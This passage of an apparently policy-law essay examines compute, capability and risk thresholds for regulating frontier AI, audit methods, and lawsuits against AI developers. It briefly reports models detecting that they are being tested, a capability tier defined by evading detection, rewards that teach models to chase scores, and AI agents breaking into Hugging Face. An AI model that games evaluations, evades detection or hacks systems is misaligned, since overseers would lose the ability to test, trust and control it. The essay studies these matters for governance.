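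People also disagree about which operations to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and developers repeat it too often to measure the total again each time. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

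Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measuring training compute mattered little, because the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20 per cent error equals about seven weeks of growth. Their argument is weaker now, because GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer.

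### Why regulators like the measure

A regulator can ask about compute before there is a model to test. Developers plan a large run months ahead and must reserve tens of thousands of chips, so nobody passes 10^26 operations by accident. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold also spares small companies. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer bought without seeing the customer's code.

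Compute had also tracked capability well. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relationships between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text. Until GPT-5, each main GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before and was clearly more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that lawmakers use compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

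### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that much smaller models, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, soon outperformed. By the six-operations rule, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

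Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, and agree that some small models could be dangerous and some large ones harmless. But they argue that compute only has to work as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results would determine which safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone only if the regulator can lift them once they prove unnecessary. They also complain that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for.

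The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hooker asks how well compute predicts risk, while Heim and Koessler ask whether regulators have anything better to use before training ends. Capability tests are more informative but require at least a partly trained model. So Hooker could be right that compute predicts risk poorly without refuting the case for using it as a filter.

But a filter has to let the regulator find most of the models that matter. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and capability, giving regulators time to adjust. Later evidence can test whether regulators had that time.

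### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has contributed more than compute to recent gains. He added that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26.

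Anthropic said only "most" and did not give a figure for each model. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. According to backslashN, Anthropic confirmed that its figures include post-training, so omitting it does not explain the low numbers.

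Anthropic benefits if people believe it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, but since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, which would bring more of its own models under regulation. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

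This is the strongest evidence yet for Hooker's view, and it undermines 10^26 as a filter even by Heim and Koessler's standards. It undermines the idea of a compute filter less, because they always said regulators would have to update the number.

The link between capability and danger is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic ran an automated audit of four recent models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. Lower scores are better, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, while the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan called the result preliminary, partly because Fable was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Even if the result holds, a capable, well-behaved model may still be more useful to a criminal than a weaker one.

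### What happens to a fixed number

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same level of capability. The compute needed after *t* years is then

10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

for a model that needs 10^26 operations today. The table also shows a threefold rate, because such estimates are uncertain.

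| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold gains | Compute needed at threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to match a model trained today with 10^26 operations would fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months and reach 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. At the threefold rate, it would fall below the threshold after about 25 months, so halving the estimated rate delays the problem by less than a year.

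The sixfold figure is an average, and a developer who doesn't know the newest techniques will not get the full benefit. The law's purpose also matters. A law meant to cover only the most advanced models can ignore one that merely matches the frontier of two years ago, but a law meant to cover every model that could help make a biological weapon cannot. Heim and Koessler note that society may adapt to older capabilities, which would be a reason to leave the threshold unchanged. That seems plausible for cyberattacks, because companies can use similar models to fix their software first, but less so for pathogens.

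### Capability from other sources

Developers can make a model much more capable after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, they reward it for solving problems, such as writing working code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's data that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from this later training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which had a larger pre-training run, was the exception.

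OpenAI's models illustrate the effect. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored only 137. Heim and Koessler knew that later improvements could match the gains from a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They left out the operations used for these improvements because there were few of them at the time. That reason is weaker now that developers run reinforcement learning on a large scale.

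Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that such models drove a recent acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. A training threshold does not count the compute used to answer. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that reasons for ten million tokens uses about 2 × 10^18 operations. That is one five-millionth of the EU's training threshold, and someone with a single difficult target could easily pay for it.

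A lawmaker can't fix this by adding training compute to the compute used to run the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that how much extra compute at the time of use makes up for less training could vary by task.

Distillation further complicates the link between compute and danger, because a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers gains some of its abilities without the compute that went into them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. That estimate covers distillation and other ways of following, such as copying methods that American companies have already proved. The EU's preamble would count the operations spent on generating the answers, but apparently not those spent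 on training the larger model.

### Measuring the result of pre-training

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for using pre-training loss instead of training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Because it measures the result of pre-training, it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

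On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also concedes that developers test on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A developer could also make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how training ends, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit on pre-training alone might also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning,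 where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores.

Compute is harder to manipulate this way, since a developer who uses less of it will normally get a weaker model unless its methods improve. But Kaplan's other two objections also apply to compute if regulators count only pre-training.

### Checking what developers report

Most developers keep their compute figures secret from competitors, and outsiders' estimates can be far off. Nesov estimated that the original training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 operations, then lowered the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure.

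Ansari assessed how regulators might check the figures companies report. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, so regulators could use those records now. But the records do not cover a developer's own data centres, and a customer could split a run between several providers. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from its power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation.

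Counters inside the chips would measure compute more directly. Nvidia's H100 chips already have some, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. At sixfold efficiency gains, a threshold chosen today would be long out of date by then.

Auditors could start sooner. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to confidential information, including how a company allocates its compute. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

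In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing by purpose. They think auditors who took extra measures beyond the basic method could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be easily accurate enough for thresholds ten times apart. A hidden cluster would be a much bigger problem than a 6 per cent error.

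### Why carbon dioxide is different

Climate scientists also regulate danger through a proxy, but theirs has a stable relationship to the harm. The nearly straight-line link between total emissions and warming, on which the German carbon budget rested, has a physical explanation. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of it, and these effects roughly cancel out. Scientists can therefore work backwards from a temperature:

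remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − warming expected from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne

In the IPCC budgets that the German judges considered, raising the warming limit from 1.5°C to 2°C allows another 750 gigatonnes of CO2, or about 150 for each tenth of a degree. The judges worried about large errors in these numbers, but nobody disputed that the relationship between emissions and warming is roughly linear.

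No such formula exists for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will cause about as much warming as one emitted in 2020, whoever emits it. But a computing operation used in training will probably yield far more capability in 2030 than in 2020, and a skilled developer gets more from it than an unskilled one. Better algorithms change what each operation can do, while better energy technology lets people burn less fuel for the same comfort but doesn't change how much warming each tonne causes.

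Emissions also add up across countries in a way that training runs do not, which is why a world budget makes sense for emissions. If ten companies each train a model with 10^25 operations, the result is not equivalent to one model trained with 10^26. Whether the ten models are more dangerous than the one depends on what they can do and who uses them.

Climate scientists measure warming in degrees, but AI researchers have no agreed scale of danger to relate to training compute. As a result, no one can tell a legislator how much additional harm to expect from raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

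### Compute as a trigger

This weak relationship may be good enough for a trigger, because early warning justifies some unnecessary reports and tests, and no other measure is available as early or as cheaply. But 10^26 now looks too high for a law that relies on compute alone. If the Commission had raised its threshold to that level, as Erben and colleagues advised, most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen outside the presumption.

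Lowering the American thresholds to 10^25 would help, but at the sixfold rate it would offset only about 15 months of progress. Regulators would have to keep revising the number or, like the Commission, have the power to designate capable models below it. They could also look at a developer's total compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company that trains its best model efficiently may still run an enormous number of chips, which are harder to hide.

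### Compute as a limit

The case for a limit is much weaker. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would not have prevented most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and it could block a large but relatively weak model while allowing a smaller, more dangerous one. It would also encourage developers to find more efficient methods, which others could then use to build capable models with too little compute for anyone to notice.

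A limit on a company's total research compute would be harder to get around. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent and uses more to serve customers. That would probably slow the company down, though perhaps by less than one might expect from such a large cut, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, as ChinaTalk points out. Regulators would also have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities.

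A legislature might still choose such a limit as a precaution. But setting it at 20 per cent would be a political judgement about how fast AI should advance, since nobody has shown that research becomes dangerous above that level.

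## Could the law limit capabilities or risk directly?

Because training compute is a rough guide to danger, lawmakers might prefer to regulate what a model can do or how much harm it is likely to cause. Frontier AI companies have been writing capability thresholds since 2023, and some laws now build on them. OpenAI, for example, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. But companies wrote these thresholds to apply to their own models, and an outside inspector would find most of them hard to use.

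### Two thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, the second of its three tiers, covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they could have found without the model.

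| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful", and enough to enable them to succeed |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |
| Result | A weapon made or obtained and used, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | A known biological or chemical threat created |

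An inspector could test OpenAI's version with a trial. One group of novices would use the model, another would use only tools from 2021, and both would attempt a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Fixing the baseline at 2021 helps because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a large difference, even after years of progress.

Neither company specifies how large the difference must be. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 100 with it. One inspector could call that significant help, and another could point out that most novices still fail. Some companies are more precise about cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues collected companies' thresholds, and the one from the AI company Magic includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new software vulnerabilities at least tenfold. An inspector could apply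 that if everyone agreed on the original cost. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" for attackers, which leaves the inspector to decide what is sufficient.

Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for novel weapons, which it rewrote in May 2026. In April, a model met this threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* if it could help attackers cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Now damage comparable to Covid-19 is enough, but the model must also be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new wording is more specific about the capability, though an inspector would need some of those specialists to judge whether a model has it.

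### A threshold for AI research

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" that it would otherwise see.

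Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If developers normally increase training compute threefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, they gain a factor of nine. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

In July 2026 Anthropic added that the rate must also be double the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed much to research. If that earlier progress had been a factor of 12 a year, the threshold would now be a factor of 144 instead of 81. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

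OpenAI's framework has a tier for models whose work is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks". An inspector could test for this by giving a model and an expert the same projects and comparing the results. But to reach the tier, a model must also be able to evade detection reliably across many kinds of test, and the better it is at this, the harder it is for an inspector to detect that ability.

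Anthropic's definition is more exact but depends on the company's whole research history. An inspector could not apply it by testing a single model.

### From a test result to a finding

OpenAI starts with automated tests that measure a stand-in for the dangerous capability, and it decides in advance which scores matter. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a high score does not prove it. So the company also asks human experts to try to get dangerous help from the model, commissions outside tests, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

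OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold because it can't show that the model is under it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has also announced that, given its test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. That is a sensible reason to add safeguards, but if a regulator gave the same reason for a ban, a company would surely contest it in court.

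Anthropic has relied less on fixed tests since October 2024, because the most accurate ones change too often. It now requires a reasoned case that a model is far enough from a threshold. By February 2026, ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Claude and that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A legal limit could hardly rest on the opinions of 16 people who work for the company it binds, even if those employees knew more than any test could reveal.

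### A doubling, more or less

In the second half of 2026, it became an open question whether Anthropic's models had crossed the same threshold. In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of two, based on leading indicators. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

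The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR also made its own estimate from benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On that evidence, neither a regulator who had to prove a doubling nor a company that had to disprove one would succeed, so a court would have to decide the case on the burden of proof.

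The choice of measure matters even more. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while overall progress had only roughly doubled. A threshold based on these estimates would have led to a very different result from one based on overall progress.

On 9 November Anthropic published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. A day later it told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the first is about one model. Expectations are worth counting because by the time faster progress appears in test scores, the research behind it is already done. But an inspector cannot repeat a forecast the way they can repeat a test.

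Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A statute could give an inspector access to this material, but much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" even for the people who saw it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

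### How reliable are the tests?

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and warned in the title of its report that capabilities were "getting harder to measure". It found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by less than four months of progress. That error would hardly matter for a reporting duty, but under a legal limit of 24 hours it could decide whether a company may sell its main product.

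Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves a task on 10 per cent of attempts. If a tester lets it try 20 times and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

if the attempts are independent. The same model could therefore score 10 per cent or 88 per cent. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques of this kind. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, partly because users may later find better tools and methods.

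A regulator could prescribe how much effort goes into testing, but Anthropic has tried something similar. Its first policy included details such as spending 1 per cent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. Anthropic dropped these details in October 2024 because specific methods can quickly go out of date and the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

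Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This suspicion does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, and the result concerns tests of behaviour, not of knowledge about pathogens. Even so, a regulator could not assume that a model which behaved well in such a test would behave equally well in ordinary use. The problem is worse for a law than for research, because companies would have a commercial interest in models that do well on the official test.

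### A voluntary limit that its author revised

Anthropic's original 2023 policy used if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would not train or deploy models without adequate ones. The threshold was therefore a self-imposed limit, though not an absolute one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to reduce the risk by other means until it could introduce the required safeguards.

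On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic said it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

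Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon match such a model can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own measures are weaker than theirs. Both conditions depend on information about rivals that Anthropic may not have, and Anthropic decides whether they are met. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company has also kept some unconditional commitments, including its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

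Anthropic announced in November that it had met the AI research threshold. By then, doing so triggered the company's own plan to do more security research, log and monitor all critical AI development, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Meeting the threshold did not automatically require the company to stop anything.

Mowshowitz expects companies to modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, whenever crossing it seems harmless (*Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic made the AI research threshold harder to meet in July but declared it met four months later, so this isn't a simple case of a company changing a threshold to avoid meeting it. The pledge to pause better supports his suspicion. A company that can rewrite its own limit is bound by it only as long as the company agrees with it. Anthropic's argument about competitors is, if anything, an argument for a law, since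 a law could bind them all.

### Starting from an acceptable risk

Capability thresholds don't explain why a particular capability is too dangerous. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that a regulator or company first state how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. Companies would then use those capabilities as their thresholds.

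The method would make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing its test results. It would also let the company change its safeguards as technology improves, provided the risk stays low enough. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and warn that a strict risk threshold would reward companies for producing low estimates. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They think regulators have the best claim to set the acceptable level, because setting it means weighing harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

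Imagine a regulator who accepts a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year that somebody uses a particular model to kill at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Experts supply the following estimates, which are invented here:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that attempt this in a year and turn to the model | 2 |
| Chance that a group gets round the model's safeguards | 0.1 |
| Chance that the model's help turns failure into a working weapon | 0.02 |
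| Chance that the group avoids detection | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attack kills at least 1,000 people | 0.1 |

Multiplying them gives the yearly risk:

2 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00004

The resulting risk is 1 in 25,000, so the company may release the model. If another expert puts the third estimate at 0.2 instead of 0.02, the risk becomes 1 in 2,500, four times the accepted level, and the company may not release it. A tenfold difference in one of the five estimates is therefore enough to reverse the decision. Disagreements of this size are realistic, since AI specialists and superforecasters differed about eightfold on the chance of extinction.

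The regulator can also work backwards to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues propose. Without the third step, the other estimates multiply to 0.002. The most help the model may give is therefore

0.0001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. This is a definite answer to the question that "significantly" and "meaningful" leave open, and a trial could test it. If 5 per cent of novices succeed without the model, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group to detect a rise to 10 per cent with reasonable confidence. But if 20 groups a year attempt an attack instead of two, the permitted help falls to half a percentage point, and the trial needs about 30,000 people in each group. So the threshold depends on guesses about terrorists as well as on tests of the model, and it could easily become too small to measure.

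### What aircraft and reactors have that AI lacks

American aviation rules set a far stricter number. Koessler and colleagues report that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear limits described earlier apply instead to the risk that a member of the public dies.

Nobody waits a billion hours to check. Engineers divide an accident into smaller failures that they can observe, estimate how often each occurs, and combine the results. American nuclear regulators first did this on a large scale in 1975, in the Reactor Safety Study. Suppose an aircraft has two control systems and needs only one of them, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

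10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

which is ten times better than the rule requires. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire, the chance is at least 10^-5 × 10^-3, or 10^-8. That is ten times too high. Engineers can look for these shared causes in tests, accident reports and near misses, and then redesign the aircraft.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why such methods transfer poorly to frontier AI. They work when engineers can list the main ways a system may fail, but a general-purpose model does many things in many settings, and nobody can fully inspect how it reaches its decisions. Its errors may also be hard to notice. Attackers add another difficulty because, unlike a faulty pump in a reactor, they deliberately look for the weakest safeguard. AI forecasters also lack the aviation industry's long record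 of failures in many similar aircraft.

### Better risk models

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. They compare two approaches. In one, analysts write out scenarios and estimate the probability and harm of each, much as in the example above. In the other, analysts build a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each probability can depend on the others and changes when new evidence arrives.

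The links can matter as much as the estimates. In the example, a skilled group is more likely than an unskilled one both to get round the safeguards and to avoid detection. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and has a 0.55 chance at each of these steps, while the others have a 0.05 chance. The average at each step is still 0.1, but the average chance of passing both is

(0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0325

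instead of 0.01. The yearly risk rises to 0.00013, about 1 in 7,700, which is above the accepted level. No expert has changed an average. A Bayesian network makes such links explicit, so that others can challenge them, but somebody still has to estimate how strong they are.

Cybercrime is probably the best place to begin. In their earlier paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues applied the method to phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Phishing is common, so researchers can check a model's predictions against what happens and correct them. Jackson and colleagues also describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, so evidence about AI's part in attacks is starting to accumulate. A risk threshold for losses from fraud could become usable well before one for engineered pandemics,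 though pandemics are the stronger reason to want a limit.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, already asks developers to estimate and model systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues observe in their work on risk modelling that the code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Companies must therefore meet a standard that experts have not agreed on.

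The Code also covers risk acceptance, which means deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. For example, the framework of OpenAI, a signatory, defines tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The company tests a model against these tiers, allows a safety margin, and considers how well its safeguards work. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is acceptable, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

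OpenAI defines a systemic risk using the same figures for deaths and damage as California's law. Those figures set a severity of harm, but none of OpenAI's tiers includes an acceptable probability, so the tiers are not risk thresholds in the full sense. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and the company is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

The largest suppliers of AI to European companies therefore already operate, nominally, under a limit on risk, but each supplier decides how much risk is too much. The written justification is the more useful part for a regulator, because the Commission can compare it with what the company did and with later incidents without first choosing a probability of its own. Showing that a company had accepted too much risk would be harder, because the Commission would need its own estimate, and the company could answer with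 an expert whose estimate was ten times lower.

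## Could a court order or uphold a limit on frontier AI?

Several claimants have asked American judges to halt or restrict the development of frontier AI, but no judge had agreed by early December 2026. Most of the claimants avoid proposing a numerical limit, unlike those in the Dutch climate cases.

### Limits that claimants have asked for

Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii-based scholar, sued OpenAI in federal court there in May 2025. Hunt sought an order keeping the company's products out of Hawaii until it could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures", according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI Inc*. These measures included a return to OpenAI's earlier promise to spend 20 per cent of its computing resources on safety research, Hunt explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Using the defendant's own figure is a clever way to avoid a dispute between experts.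 The judge did not consider the figure because Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring the case. According to Midpage's summary, the alleged injury was too speculative, and expertise in AI safety did not give Hunt a personal stake.

OpenAI had also argued that the law of public nuisance, which protects rights shared by the whole community, does not cover "potential and abstract harm". It said a judge would have to weigh "competing society-wide policy interests" to decide such a case (MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). In 2024, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, told consumers suing OpenAI that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting" (ciplawyer.cn, 2024).

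Claimants have had more to cite since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the motion quotes OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models a few days earlier.

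Uthmeier is asking for a limit that OpenAI could cross only with permission. The judge would not need to set a numerical threshold, but the independent reviewer would still have to decide what is safe enough. The order might also have little effect outside Florida, since the statute behind it provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

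Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They want a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)). Montana's complaint relies on expert consensus. Attorney general Austin Knudsen wrote in it that experts and insiders "nearly universally agree" that AI companies must have safeguards (Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). That is probably true, but a judge could not use it to decide which safeguards are enough.

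Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, made the broadest request when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, reports that the nonprofits want the court to bar each company from building or deploying anything more capable than its current most advanced model, and to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own. Their only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, and they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

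Freezing each company's models at their present level of capability would spare the judge from choosing a number, but the company with the most capable model would keep the highest limit. A competitor with a weaker model would have to stay behind even if its safeguards were better. The judge would also need a way to compare models. If a new model were better at biology and worse at programming than the old one, the parties would surely disagree about whether it was more capable.

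Judges have been more willing to act on specific dangers. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Because the order concerned one user and one likely victim, the judge didn't have to decide what level of risk is acceptable in general.

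### A hypothetical claim against the Dutch state

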